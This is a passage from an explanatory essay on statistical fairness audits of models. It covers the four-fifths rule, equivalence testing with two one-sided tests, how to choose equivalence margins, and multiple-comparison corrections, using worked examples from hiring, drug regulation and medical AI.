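| 2% and 1% | 1 point | 0.50 | Fails | Passes |

If 99% of one group and 98% of another pass a test, the impact ratio is 0.99, far above four-fifths, but the second group fails twice as often. Such a difference matters in a case like the Boston drug test, where an officer who fails may lose their job.

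One reply is that both scales are useful. The difference gives the number of extra people affected, which in the exam example is 1,000 more false accusations for every 100,000 honest students. The ratio shows how unevenly a burden falls, which may be more informative when the outcome is rare and serious. Auditors can report both, but to reach a verdict they have to choose a scale before they see the data, and they have to justify that choice as well as the size of the margin. Otherwise a developer can nearly always report a small number by citing the ratio when rates are high and the difference when they are low.

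### A screening rule as a standard of fairness

Raghavan and Kim mainly object that computer scientists and companies treat the four-fifths rule as a legal standard, which it has never been. The Supreme Court noted in 1988 that critics had attacked the rule on technical grounds and that it had served the courts only as a rule of thumb. In disparate impact cases, courts have ruled against employers with ratios above the rule's 0.8 threshold, and have declined to act on ratios below it when samples were small.

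The history also shows why 0.8 is a poor definition of equal treatment. The agencies wanted to focus on what they called "serious discrepancies", and a threshold for that purpose should be lenient so that investigators can skip the many cases that deserve less of their time. A model with a ratio of 0.81 selects 81 people from one group for every 100 it selects from an equally large group. An agency with few investigators might reasonably leave that model alone, but it would be odd to say the model treats the two groups alike.

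Raghavan and Kim also warn that developers can game such a ratio when they use it as a target. A developer might adjust a model until the ratio on the test data just reaches 0.8. Because the developer chose the version that happened to do well on those data, the ratio will probably be lower for new applicants.

Defenders of the 0.8 threshold could answer that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and that a well-known one at least prevents developers from choosing their own after seeing the results. A shared threshold does have that benefit, and it also makes audits easier to compare. The claim that "the impact ratio was above 0.8" is clear and checkable. But when a developer shortens it to "the model is fair", readers can no longer tell that the standard allowed a shortfall of up to a fifth.

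### Small gaps over many decisions

A small gap between groups may matter a great deal when a model makes millions of decisions. If a screening model processes ten million applications a year from each of two groups and shortlists one group at a rate one percentage point lower, that group gets 100,000 fewer shortlist places a year. Saravi and colleagues warned about this kind of accumulation in dental advice.

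Gaps also grow when people have to pass several stages. Suppose an employer uses a résumé filter, an online test, a recorded interview and a final ranking, and each has an impact ratio of 0.9. Every stage passes the four-fifths rule. If the ratios hold among the people who reach each stage, the ratio for the whole process is

$$0.9^4 \approx 0.66,$$

which fails it. The Guidelines partly anticipated this by applying the validation requirement to the adverse impact of the total selection process. Vendors that each supply one stage may see only their own ratio.

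Repetition does not always widen a gap, however. Suppose people from one group have a 10% chance of an interview each time they apply for a job, and people from another have a 9% chance. If the applications are independent and everyone sends ten, about 65% of the first group and 61% of the second will get at least one interview, so the gap grows from one percentage point to about four. If everyone sends fifty, the figures are 99.5% and 99.1%, and the gap shrinks to less than half a point. The applications are unlikely to be independent when many employers use the same model, since a résumé that it ranks low at one firm will probably rank low at the others.

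Whether a gap is small enough to disregard therefore depends on how people will use the model, as well as on the size of the gap measured in the audit. A one-point gap may be harmless in a tool that one firm uses to arrange a few hundred interviews, but serious in the first of four filters that most large employers share. A threshold set for a single decision is of little use in the second case, so the auditor needs to estimate the gap at the end of the process, among the people subject to all of it.

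## The view that equal treatment must be demonstrated

An audit with 50 cases per group can easily find no significant difference, or a gap of less than five points, even if the model treats the groups quite differently. People who hold the third view therefore think a parity claim is justified only if the data rule out every disparity beyond a stated margin, however small the observed gap is. Müller and colleagues met this standard when they tested their speech detector against a two-point margin.

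The usual tool is an equivalence test. The auditor assumes that the disparity is at least as large as the margin and rejects that assumption only if the data are strong enough evidence against it. Lakens, Scheel and Isager (2018) explain in *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research* that this means checking whether the observed effect would be surprisingly small if the true effect were large enough to matter.

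### How two one-sided tests work

Suppose a model approves 60% of the applicants in group A and 58% in group B, with 2,000 applicants in each. Before collecting the data, the auditor decided that a disparity of five percentage points would matter. Write $\delta$ for the true disparity (A's approval rate minus B's) and $M$ for the margin. The parity claim is false if the model favours group A by at least five points, or if it favours group B by at least five points. Two one-sided tests (TOST) treat each possibility as a null hypothesis, the presumption that the data must overturn:

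$$H_A: \delta \ge M \qquad\text{and}\qquad H_B: \delta \le -M.$$

The auditor calculates one statistic for each, where $d$ is the observed gap and SE its standard error:

$$z_A = \frac{M - d}{\mathrm{SE}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad z_B = \frac{d + M}{\mathrm{SE}}.$$

Each statistic is the distance from the observed gap to one edge of the margin, in standard errors. The auditor rejects a null hypothesis if its statistic is at least 1.645, which would happen by chance 5% of the time if the true gap were exactly at that edge. Small samples need a slightly higher cut-off. The auditor can claim equivalence only after rejecting both null hypotheses.

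In the example, the standard error is 1.555 points, so $z_A$ is 3/1.555, or 1.93, and $z_B$ is 7/1.555, or 4.50. Both exceed 1.645, so the model passes. Auditors usually report only the larger of the two p-values, here 0.027, because if that test succeeds, the other must too.

Running two tests at 5% each still keeps the risk of a false claim to at most 5%. The model cannot favour both groups by five points at once, so at most one of the null hypotheses is true, and the auditor makes a false claim only if the tests reject that one.

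The same rule works as a check on a confidence interval. Rearranging the two conditions gives

$$d + 1.645\,\mathrm{SE} \le M \qquad\text{and}\qquad d - 1.645\,\mathrm{SE} \ge -M,$$

and the left-hand sides are the two ends of a 90% confidence interval. The auditor can therefore skip the statistics and see whether the 90% interval lies inside the margin. The level is 90% because such an interval leaves out 5% on each side, and each one-sided test uses one side. This can affect the verdict. Here the 90% interval runs from −0.6 to 4.6 points, inside the margin, but the 95% interval runs from about −1.05 to 5.05. An auditor who insisted on a 95% interval would in effect run each test at 2.5%, and this model would narrowly fail.

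### Four verdicts

With only 200 applicants per group and the same approval rates, the 90% interval runs from about −6 to +10 points. The result is inconclusive because the auditor can rule out neither a gap of zero nor a five-point gap in either direction. No result could have passed at this sample size, because the interval extends about eight points on each side of the estimate and would cross the five-point margin even if the observed gap were zero.

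With 20,000 applicants per group, the interval runs from 1.2 to 2.8 points. The gap is highly significant, and the groups are also equivalent within five points. Both findings can hold because a gap of two points is different from zero and smaller than five.

A model would clearly fail if it approved 60% of one group and 52% of the other, with 2,000 applicants in each. The interval for the difference would run from 5.4 to 10.6 points, entirely beyond the margin.

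| Approval rates | Applicants per group | 90% interval for the gap (points) | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent within five points? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 58% | 200 | −6.1 to 10.1 | No | No | Inconclusive |
| 60% and 58% | 2,000 | −0.6 to 4.6 | No | Yes | Equivalent, with no gap detected |
| 60% and 58% | 20,000 | 1.2 to 2.8 | Yes | Yes | Equivalent, with a small real gap |
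| 60% and 52% | 2,000 | 5.4 to 10.6 | Yes | No | Different by more than the margin |

A significant gap that fails the equivalence test may still be within the margin. If the rates were 60% and 54%, again with 2,000 applicants per group, the interval would run from 3.4 to 8.6 points. The auditor would know that the model favours group A, but not whether by more than five points.

### Generic drugs and the power approach

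TOST comes from drug regulation. To sell a generic drug, a company has to show that the drug is bioequivalent to the original, meaning that about as much of the active ingredient reaches the blood. In the 1980s, many companies tested for a difference between the two drugs. If they found no significant difference, and the study had an estimated power of at least 80% to detect a difference large enough to matter, they declared the drugs equivalent. People who think that finding no significant difference is enough to show equal treatment make the same argument when they appeal to a study's high power.

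In *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (1987), Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), showed why this is a poor rule. In one example, a difference of 20 units would matter. If a small study finds a difference of 10 units with a standard error of 6, the difference is not significant, the estimated power is adequate, and the drugs pass. If the standard error is 2 instead, the same difference is significant and the drugs fail, even though the second result is much better evidence that the true difference is below 20. Under TOST, the drugs pass only with the smaller standard error.

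The power approach also does not keep the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence at 5%. Schuirmann calculated that this risk could reach 6% in a study with 12 people and 9.6% in one with about 42, and that it would approach 20% in very large studies. Companies that tested for a difference at the 5% level often assumed that this risk was 5% too.

In 1992 the FDA recommended TOST for these studies. Under the agency's *Guidance for Industry*, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two drugs' averages should usually lie between 80% and 125%. Companies still use equivalence criteria for this purpose, and the FDA's current guidance on applying them is *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2026).

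The lower limit of 80% happens to match the four-fifths rule, but the drug standard is much harder to meet because it applies to the whole interval. A generic drug with an observed ratio of 0.85 and an interval from 0.75 to 0.96 would fail, while a hiring tool with the same figures would satisfy the four-fifths rule, which applies only to the observed ratio.

### Testing in one direction

Researchers use a non-inferiority test, which is one half of TOST, when only one direction of difference matters. For example, a hospital might accept a cheaper treatment that is very slightly worse than the standard one, and it would not object to one that is better.

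An auditor concerned only about harm to group B would test $H_A$ and ignore $H_B$. With 2,000 applicants per group, the auditor can reject $H_A$ and conclude that group B is not worse off by five points or more. But a model that approved 60% of group A and 80% of group B would also pass this test. To show that the model treats the groups alike, the auditor would have to run a second non-inferiority test on behalf of group A, and the two tests together are TOST. Some statistical software reports all of these results together. The p-value for equivalence is the larger of the two one-sided p-values in every example in *Equivalence Tests*, a tutorial for one such package, marginaleffects.

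The auditor needs to choose the direction before seeing the data. Otherwise a developer could see which group did better and report only that this group was not worse off.

### Who has to supply the evidence

An auditor can start from any of three presumptions, and each puts the burden of proof on a different person.

| Presumption | What the auditor can conclude by rejecting it | Who needs the evidence |
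|---|---|---|
| The gap is zero | There is a gap | Someone who says the model treats the groups differently |
| The gap is at least as large as the margin | The gap is smaller than the margin | Someone who says the model treats the groups alike |
| The gap is within the margin | The gap is larger than the margin | Someone who says the gap is unacceptably large |

When data are scarce, a test cannot reject the presumption it starts with. The audit with 200 applicants per group cannot reject the presumption that the gap is zero, that it is at least five points, or that it is less than five points. These cannot all be true, so an auditor who treats an unrejected presumption as a finding could reach contradictory conclusions from the same data.

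A minimum-effect test presumes that the gap is within the margin. According to the textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, it usually needs more data than a test against zero, because the value to be rejected is closer to the observed effect. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) developed a test of this kind for AI models in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*. It certifies only violations, unlike the "certificate of fairness" they had earlier proposed with a fourth researcher.

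The method produces a lower confidence bound for the disparity. If the bound is above the margin, called the tolerance, the auditor certifies a violation. If it is between zero and the tolerance, there is evidence of a disparity but not of an unacceptable one. The test's error rate is set for a model whose disparity is exactly at the tolerance, because that is the acceptable model most likely to be flagged by chance. In large samples, the test wrongly flags such a model 5% of the time and almost never flags models well within the tolerance.

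This test gives developers strong protection, but it misses many violations. Tang and colleagues therefore offer separate screening tests for early warnings, which they say auditors should not treat as formal findings. With their settings, the more sensitive one flags a model whose disparity is exactly at the tolerance about 12.6% of the time. In one simulation, they divided 1,000 observations among 26 groups, set the tolerance at 0.25 standard deviations, and gave every group a true disparity of 0.45, nearly twice the tolerance. After a correction for testing many groups, the screening test caught 46% of the violations and the certification test caught 12%.

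They also returned to the COMPAS data and found, with 90% confidence, that reoffending rates for Black and White defendants rated as higher risk differed by at least about 2.5 points. This is a violation if the tolerance is one point, but they could not certify a violation with a tolerance of three. That does not establish parity within three points, because the 95% interval in their earlier paper extended to 5.8. The 2.5-point bound is also probably somewhat too high, because the calculation treats the rate for White defendants as known almost exactly, when it is an estimate from the same 2,174 records.

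Other new fairness tests also use fairness as the null hypothesis. *Wasserstein Projection Distance for Fairness Testing of Regression Models* (Li, Park and Dao Duc, 2026) presents one for models that predict a number, such as a student's grade. The test can include a tolerance, and in the paper's experiments it flagged fewer fair models as unfair than permutation tests did.

People can also make the opposite mistake and treat a failed equivalence test as evidence of bias. Schuirmann stated that a study that fails to show equivalence has not shown a difference, and that a later study of the same products might succeed. The model in the 200-applicant audit may treat the groups alike, but its developer cannot claim that yet.

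The right presumption depends on the claim the auditor wants to make. A regulator who plans to fine a developer should have to show that the gap exceeds the margin, while a developer who advertises equal treatment should have to show that it doesn't. A single 90% confidence interval for the gap is enough for both purposes. It justifies a claim of parity if it lies entirely inside the margin and an accusation if it lies entirely outside. Otherwise, the auditor needs more data.

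A Bayesian analysis avoids these presumptions. The auditor starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the disparity before the audit, and updates it with the data to get the probability that the disparity lies in a "region of practical equivalence", another name for the margin. If the prior treats every disparity as equally likely, this probability in the 60% and 58% example is about 65% with 200 applicants per group and 97% with 2,000. Many readers will find this easier to interpret than a p-value. However, the auditor has to defend the prior as well as the margin, and a developer who starts with a strong belief that its model is fair will need less data to confirm it.

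### One diagnostic model for men and women

Ashiri-Prossner and Benjamini (2023), in *Logistic Regression Equivalence*, used equivalence tests to examine whether the same diagnostic model could be used for both men and women. They studied MATAL, a set of computer-based tests that Israeli universities use to diagnose learning disabilities. MATAL has been used to diagnose more than 40,000 people since 2007. For each disability, it uses a logistic regression, a model that converts a person's test scores into the probability of a diagnosis.

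Separate models would mean extra work for the experts who use MATAL, because they would have to learn to interpret both. Its developers would therefore prefer to find no difference, and an ordinary significance test would give them an incentive to collect poor data. Ashiri-Prossner and Benjamini argue that equivalence testing reverses this incentive, since developers need precise data to pass.

They fitted one model to 3,000 women and another to 3,000 men, then compared the models on 1,000 more people of each sex. To protect privacy, they generated these people's data from distributions that they had estimated from real records. They ran three equivalence tests:

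- **Coefficients.** They compared the weights that the two models give to each test score, with a nominal allowance of 0.1 per coefficient.
- **Individual predictions.** They measured how far a person's predicted log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of a diagnosis) moved, on average, when they swapped one model for the other. The margin was roughly the shift that would be enough to change the diagnosis of the 7.5% of people closest to the cut-off.
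- **Accuracy.** They compared the models' Brier scores, which average the squared errors of the predicted probabilities. The ratio of the two scores had to lie between 0.83 and 1.21.

For dysgraphia, a writing disability, the two models had equivalent coefficients and equivalent accuracy for both sexes. Their individual predictions were equivalent for women but not for men. All of these comparisons showed a difference in the ordinary significance tests. For dyscalculia, which affects arithmetic, the models were equivalent only in accuracy. Someone who tested accuracy alone would have concluded that the models were interchangeable, even though the researchers could not show that the models gave individual people similar predictions.

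Swapping the dysgraphia models moved women's log-odds by 0.498 on average, against a margin of 0.528, and men's by 0.678, against a margin of 0.435. The margins differ because the researchers derived each one from the predictions for that sex, which they call "a bit unorthodox". The women's result would also have failed under the men's margin. The allowance for coefficients was looser than it sounds, because the test combines all the differences into a single weighted distance. The dysgraphia models passed even though two of their four coefficients differed by more than 0.1, one of them by 0.29.

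### An insurer's tool

Anterior, a US company, sells software for prior authorisation, the process in which a health insurer decides whether to cover a treatment before the patient receives it. The software reads the patient's records and either recommends approval or passes the case to a human reviewer. Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026), in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, compared the software's recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 cases.

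They measured error rates, counting both wrongful approvals and unnecessary referrals to a reviewer. They rejected approval rates because medical guidelines can legitimately differ by age or sex, so a perfectly accurate system would approve some groups more often. They set a margin of five percentage points in advance and required the 95% interval to lie inside it, which is stricter than standard TOST.

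| Groups compared | Error rates | 95% interval for the gap (points) | p-value against zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 5.8% and 6.3% | −1.7 to 0.7 | 0.36 |
| Ages 22–50 and over 50 | 5.8% and 6.3% | −1.7 to 0.7 | 0.43 |
| Lower and higher socioeconomic status | 5.9% and 5.7% | −2.6 to 2.8 | 0.92 |
| Non-white and White | 6.7% and 7.3% | −4.8 to 3.7 | 0.80 |

Selvaraj and colleagues concluded that the system performed consistently by sex, age and socioeconomic status, but called the result for race inconclusive. Only 920 of the cases had a usable record of race or ethnicity. The interval for race was just inside the margin, so the result would have passed by their stated rule, but the study had only 51% power to detect a five-point gap by race. When they adjusted for the medical guideline and one other characteristic at a time, all three resulting intervals crossed the margin.

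The adjusted intervals are a good reason for caution. Low power alone would be a weaker reason, because an interval inside the margin already accounts for sample size. In either case, the choice of test matters a great deal. An auditor who relied on non-significance would have cleared the system on race (p = 0.80) more readily than on sex.

A five-point margin is also wide for error rates of about 6%. If one group had an error rate of 5.8% and another had 10.8%, the second rate would be nearly twice the first, but the difference would be only five points. The results for sex and age do not depend on this wide margin, since both intervals would fit within two points.

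The use of total error rate as the measure is a bigger limitation. An unnecessary referral can delay a patient's treatment, whereas a wrongful approval mainly costs the insurer money, so two groups with the same total error rate could have very different numbers of delays. The nurses' decisions also serve as the correct answers, so if the nurses treat two groups differently and the software copies them, the error rates will not differ. Selvaraj and colleagues acknowledge that the nurses' judgements may be biased, which an equivalence test cannot correct for, however narrow its interval.

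### Does a margin license discrimination?

One objection to equivalence testing is that it lets developers discriminate up to the margin. With 20,000 applicants per group and a five-point margin, a model would pass with an observed gap of up to about 4.2 points. That gap would be highly statistically significant. The developer would therefore know that its model favours one group and could still claim equivalence.

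This is partly true. The test supports the claim that the disparity is smaller than five points, and a developer who shortens this to "our model treats everyone equally" is misleading people. Reporting the interval would let readers see that it excludes zero.

A small gap can also have an indefensible cause. Suppose a developer discovers that its model slightly lowers the score of every applicant with a woman's name. The developer should fix this even if the gap is well within the margin, for the reason Tobia gives about employers' unnecessary practices. An equivalence test measures only the size of a disparity, so passing one does not justify its cause.

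But the objection does not justify going back to testing against zero. No finite amount of data can show that a disparity is exactly zero, so every method lets some disparities through. In the earlier example, a model with true approval rates of 60% and 55% usually passed a test against zero with 200 cases per group. The same model would never pass an equivalence test with a five-point margin at that sample size, and would pass at most about 5% of the time at any other. People who worry about tolerated discrimination therefore have more reason to prefer the equivalence test, and can argue for a smaller margin if five points seems too large.

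### Does the verdict depend on the margin?

A model that approves 60% of one group and 58% of another, with 2,000 applicants in each, passes an equivalence test with a margin of five percentage points, but the result is inconclusive if the margin is four. A developer who chooses the margin after seeing the confidence interval can always choose one wide enough to pass.

Schuirmann held that experts in medicine and biopharmaceutics should set the limits for drugs, "not … the statistician". For a hiring or lending model, the equivalent experts would be people who understand how a gap affects applicants, and they would need to agree on a margin before the audit. Justifying a particular number is a separate and hard problem. The other two views share it, because a fixed threshold is itself a margin and a test against zero has a margin set by its sample size.

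If a developer publishes the interval, the choice of margin matters less because readers can apply their own. The smallest margin at which the model would pass is the end of the interval farther from zero. In the example, this is 4.6 points with 2,000 applicants per group and 2.8 with 20,000. For Anterior's system, using its 95% intervals, it is 1.7 points for sex and 4.8 for race before adjustment. Someone who would accept a gap of up to three points can therefore accept the company's claim about sex and reject any similar claim about race. Readers can't make this judgment if a developer reports only "no significant difference (p = 0.20)".

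## How large a difference should count

Readers who apply their own margin to a published interval must first choose one. Statisticians' general answer dates from 1954, when Hodges and Lehmann proposed testing whether two averages differ by more than "the smallest difference of practical interest". *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* credits them with the idea, which researchers now call the smallest effect size of interest, and advises setting the figure in advance. *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research* explains several ways to set it, and the choice between them can reverse a test's conclusion.

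In the textbook chapter's invented example, researchers tire people out by having them carry heavy boxes and want to show that this does not also change their mood. With 200 people in each group, average mood differs by 0.32 points on a rating scale, and the 90% interval runs from 0.14 to just under 0.50. The study narrowly passes with a margin of 0.5 points. If the researchers had used the common convention of 0.2 standard deviations, the margin would have been about 0.22 points and the same data would have failed.

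### Harm to one person

One way to set a margin is to estimate how much a gap would harm people in the group that does worse. If one interview in ten leads to a job offer, a five-point gap in interview rates produces a half-point gap in offers, provided both groups do equally well in interviews. Someone who would tolerate a half-point gap in offers can therefore defend a five-point margin for interviews. In a hospital triage model, where a missed case can be fatal, a five-point margin would be indefensible. This approach bases the margin on how the model is used, but it requires people to agree on how bad each outcome is.

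A small average difference can hide serious harm to a few people. If a lender approves one group one percentage point less often, about one applicant in a hundred from that group loses a whole loan and the others lose nothing. An auditor who asks whether a typical applicant would notice the gap will nearly always conclude that it is negligible.

### Harm summed over all uses

Adding up the harm counts the people who lose out. If a model makes a million decisions about each group, a one-point gap changes

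$$0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 10{,}000$$

outcomes. The group that does worse gets 10,000 fewer approvals than it would at the other group's rate.

That is a good reason to measure the gap precisely and look for its cause. It does not show that a one-point margin is too wide. Each applicant's chance of approval falls by one point whether the model handles a thousand applications or a billion, and any gap above zero will affect many people if the volume is high enough. An auditor who sets the margin by capping the total harm lets volume decide everything, as a cap of 1,000 changed outcomes shows:

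| Decisions per group | Outcomes changed by a one-point gap | Margin that keeps the total to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 points |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1 point |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 points |
| 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.01 points |

Under this cap, a lender with 10,000 applications per group could approve one group almost ten percentage points less often and still pass. Ten lenders with 100,000 applications per group could each have a gap just under one point and together change nearly 10,000 outcomes, while a single lender handling the same million could change only 1,000. The strictest margins are also nearly impossible to test. If both true approval rates were 60%, an auditor would need about four million independent cases per group, four times as many as the single lender handles, for 80% power to show that the gap is below 0.1 points.

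It therefore seems better to base the margin on the harm to each person and to report the total harm beside it, with its uncertainty. If the interval for the gap runs from −0.2 to 0.8 percentage points, the total over a million decisions lies between 2,000 outcomes in the group's favour and 8,000 against it. A regulator can weigh those figures against the cost of fixing the model, even if the model has passed the equivalence test.

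### Figures borrowed from law or earlier research

A legal threshold such as the four-fifths rule has the advantage that an authority chose it for reasons unrelated to the audit. But it may mean something quite different when an auditor applies it to another measure.

In *Statistical Inference for Individual Fairness*, Maity, Xue and colleagues (2021) adapt the four-fifths rule to test whether a model treats similar people similarly. For each record in the audit data, they search for a similar person for whom the model does worse. The two may differ in protected attributes such as sex or race. They compare the model's loss, a numerical penalty for wrong or unsure predictions, on the two records. They invert the four-fifths ratio and allow the loss to rise, on average, to 1.25 times its original value. They acknowledge that the right tolerance varies with the application.

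A limit of 1.25 on the ratio of losses is not interchangeable with the four-fifths rule, because a loss is a bad outcome and a selection is a good one. Selection rates of 80% and 64% satisfy the four-fifths rule, but the rejection rates are 20% and 36%, a ratio of 1.8. Selection rates of 10% and 7% break the rule, but the rejection rates of 90% and 93% have a ratio of only 1.03. A limit of 1.25 on a bad outcome can therefore be much stricter or much looser than the four-fifths rule. Maity and colleagues' test also starts from the assumption that the model is within the tolerance, so a pass does not show that the ratio is below 1.25.

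Researchers can instead set the margin at the size of a previously published effect, as a 2026 audit of AI hiring decisions did. This makes sense for replications, because a finding has failed to replicate if new data rule out an effect as large as the original. Psychologists adopted equivalence tests partly to check findings they suspected were false, such as Daryl Bem's apparent evidence that people can foresee the future.

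If employers have favoured one group by four points, a model with a three-point gap improves on them but still may not treat the groups alike, as a parity claim requires. Published effects also tend to be too large, because significant results are easier to publish. In the earlier audit, with 200 cases per group and a true gap of five points, only an observed gap of about 9.7 points or more was significant. An auditor who took a margin from such a result would be using nearly twice the true gap.

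### Noise and conventional effect sizes

AI researchers have begun to use equivalence tests, but most of these studies compare models or test conditions rather than demographic groups. These studies often base their margins on measurement noise or a statistical convention.

*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (Kim, Zouhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether translators' scores reflect inconsistency within a document. Ten professional translators scored English-to-Korean translations on a 100-point scale. Some documents came from a single translation system, while others mixed passages from several systems and so read inconsistently. The researchers chose an equivalence margin of three points because it was about 0.2 standard deviations and smaller than the typical disagreement between annotators. The consistent documents scored 1.00 point lower on average, with a 90%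 interval from −2.05 to +0.04. The whole interval fell within the margin, so the scores for the two kinds of document counted as equivalent.

Disagreement between annotators is a weak basis for a margin. Random ten-point differences between two people's scores for the same translation largely average out over thousands of ratings, but a consistent two-point gap remains. Basing the margin on noise also means that a less reliable scale would justify a wider margin. And three points is not obviously negligible on this scale, which researchers use to rank translation systems. When Kim and colleagues ranked nine systems and a human translator on the consistent documents, eight of the nine gaps between adjacent ranks were smaller than three points.

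Researchers can use the conventional margin of 0.2 standard deviations for measures with different units. An (2026), in *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research*, used it to compare official SAT maths questions with questions written by two language models. An regarded differences below 0.2 as trivial by convention, thought 0.3 too lenient, and rejected 0.1 because it would need impractically large samples. Two models graded all the questions on 24 criteria, and between 9 and 12 criteria passed the equivalence test, depending on the grader and the method of analysis.

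The last reason concerns how small a difference the study could detect, which is separate from how large a difference matters. With two independent sets of questions and no true difference, 80% power requires about 1,700 questions per set at a margin of 0.1, compared with about 430 at 0.2. An's study had roughly 1,000 per set, and the official bank contained only 1,071 multiple-choice questions. That was a real constraint, but it gives no reason to think that a difference of 0.15 is harmless. Lakens (2016) also treated feasibility as a possible basis for a margin, along with benchmarks such as a medium effect of 0.5. Someone auditing a language model has less excuse, since another thousand prompts usually cost little.

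A standard deviation is also an unstable unit. The official questions' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.27 points under one of An's graders and 0.49 under the other, so a margin of 0.2 standard deviations would be about 0.05 points with the first grader and 0.10 with the second. Even "small" differences in scores can have large effects on decisions. When an employer interviews only the top-scoring 5%, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations can produce an impact ratio of about 0.65, as in the earlier hiring example. At 0.5 standard deviations, the ratio would be about 0.32.

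A better argument for a conventional margin is that in large datasets almost everything correlates slightly with everything else, for reasons of no theoretical interest. According to the textbook chapter, some researchers therefore test against a correlation of 0.1, which is about 0.2 standard deviations for two groups of equal size. This is sensible for testing a psychological theory but less convincing for a parity claim, because applicants lose just as much if a model marks them down for an incidental reason, such as the region their names suggest.

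### Trying several margins

Reporting the test's outcome at several margins makes the conclusion less dependent on any one of them. Kim and colleagues also reported results at five and seven points, but any result that passes at three points must pass at both of these, so the wider margins added no information. A two-point margin would have been informative, because their main comparison would have narrowly failed.

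In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) had 47 people rate how faithfully ten models' answers matched expert reference answers. Eight models deviated from the references by 78–81% on average, and the researchers tested whether these eight were equivalent to one another. All 28 pairs passed with a margin of five percentage points, and 24 passed with a narrower margin of three. The researchers also list seven points as a lenient check, but it could not have changed any verdict because every pair had already passed at five.

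The paper calls its five-point margin pre-specified, but justifies it by comparison with a gap of 30 to 48 points, found in the same study, between eight of the models and the other two. Even if the researchers chose the margin beforehand, they arrived at this reason after seeing the results. It is also a poor reason, because a much larger difference elsewhere does not make a five-point difference harmless.

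The passing results are also hard to reconcile with the paper's own intervals. Llama deviated by 77.6% and ChatGPT by 80.4%. Combining their published intervals, as in the unpaired test the paper names, gives a 90% interval for the difference that extends to about 6.6 points, beyond the margin. A paired comparison across the same 62 questions would be more precise and might pass.

### Margins read off the data

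Researchers can also calculate the smallest margin at which their result would pass an equivalence test. Zhang and Yang (2026) did this in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, which examines what happens when a newer language model replaces an older one as a grader of research proposals. In one experiment, they gave both versions the same facts about each proposal to see whether their scores would move closer together. The estimated effect was 0.060 standard deviations, and the smallest passing margin was 0.143.

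Zhang and Yang call this figure an exclusion bound, meaning that the data rule out effects of 0.143 or more at the 5% level. They say it does not establish equivalence, because they had not decided beforehand that smaller effects were unimportant. They add that effects below a bound could still accumulate if a pipeline runs repeatedly.

Any study, however little data it has, passes an equivalence test if the margin is set at the study's own exclusion bound. The usual 5% limit on false claims of equivalence applies only to a margin fixed in advance. One of Zhang and Yang's replications covered only 33 proposals and had an exclusion bound of 0.427 standard deviations. They considered this too wide to defend as a margin and called the result inconclusive.

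In the earlier example, with approval rates of 60% and 58% and 2,000 applicants per group, the developer can say that the data rule out a gap of more than 4.6 points. But calling the rates "equivalent within 4.6 points" would suggest that someone had judged a gap of that size to be negligible.

### Who sets the margin, and when

A defensible margin depends first on who bears the harm. The formulas in the textbook chapter allow different upper and lower limits. For example, an auditor of a medical tool could tolerate a gap of three points against one group but only one point against another that already waits longer for care.

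Who chooses the margin also matters, because a developer benefits from a wide one, while the people whom a difference in treatment would disadvantage benefit from a narrow one. A margin that both accept, or that a regulator sets after hearing from both, is more credible than one the developer picks alone.

Finally, readers need to know when the margin was chosen. *When are scientific findings deemed practically or theoretically relevant?* (2025), a review of psychological studies that tested for effects above a minimum size, found that researchers sometimes set the minimum after collecting their data, or left the timing unclear. Zhang and Yang recorded cryptographic hashes of their settings, prompts and analysis code before each stage of their study. A hash is a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone edits the file, so it can later prove that the file is unaltered. A developer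 could likewise publish a dated hash of the margin and the reasons for it before an audit begins. Without a record of this kind, readers should treat the margin as an exclusion bound when a result only just passes.

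## Testing many groups and many measures at once

An audit rarely makes just one comparison. If an auditor compares a hiring model's treatment of four racial groups with that of a reference group, on nine measures, that makes 36 tests. Suppose the model treats everyone alike and the tests are independent. The chance that at least one result is significant at the 5% level is

$$1 - 0.95^{36} \approx 0.84.$$

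An auditor who treated any statistically significant gap as bias would wrongly label about five in six fair models biased. Comparisons that share a reference group are correlated, which usually lowers this error rate, but the rate stays far above 5%.

### Family-wise error and false discoveries

A family is the set of tests behind a conclusion, and the family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive among them. The Bonferroni correction keeps this rate at 5% or less by dividing 5% by the number of tests. With 36 tests, a gap counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.05/36, or about 0.0014. The chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the 36 individual chances, which is at most 5%, even if the tests are correlated.

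Holm's procedure is slightly less strict than the Bonferroni correction. The auditor sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. *A More Powerful Familywise Error Control Procedure for Evaluating Mean Equivalence* (Davidson and Cribbie, 2020) explains that Holm's procedure has at least as much power as Bonferroni and still controls the family-wise error rate.

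The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results that the auditor declares significant. With a limit of 5%, an auditor who declares 40 gaps should expect no more than about two of them to be false. The procedure has three steps:

1. Sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the $k$-th p-value with $0.05 \times k/m$.
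3. Find the largest $k$ whose p-value is at or below its cut-off, and declare that result and every one before it significant.

Suppose an audit makes ten comparisons, and six of them have p-values below 0.05:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off | Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 2 | 0.0052 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.0100 |
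| 3 | 0.0160 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.0150 |
| 4 | 0.0190 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.0200 |
| 5 | 0.0300 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 |
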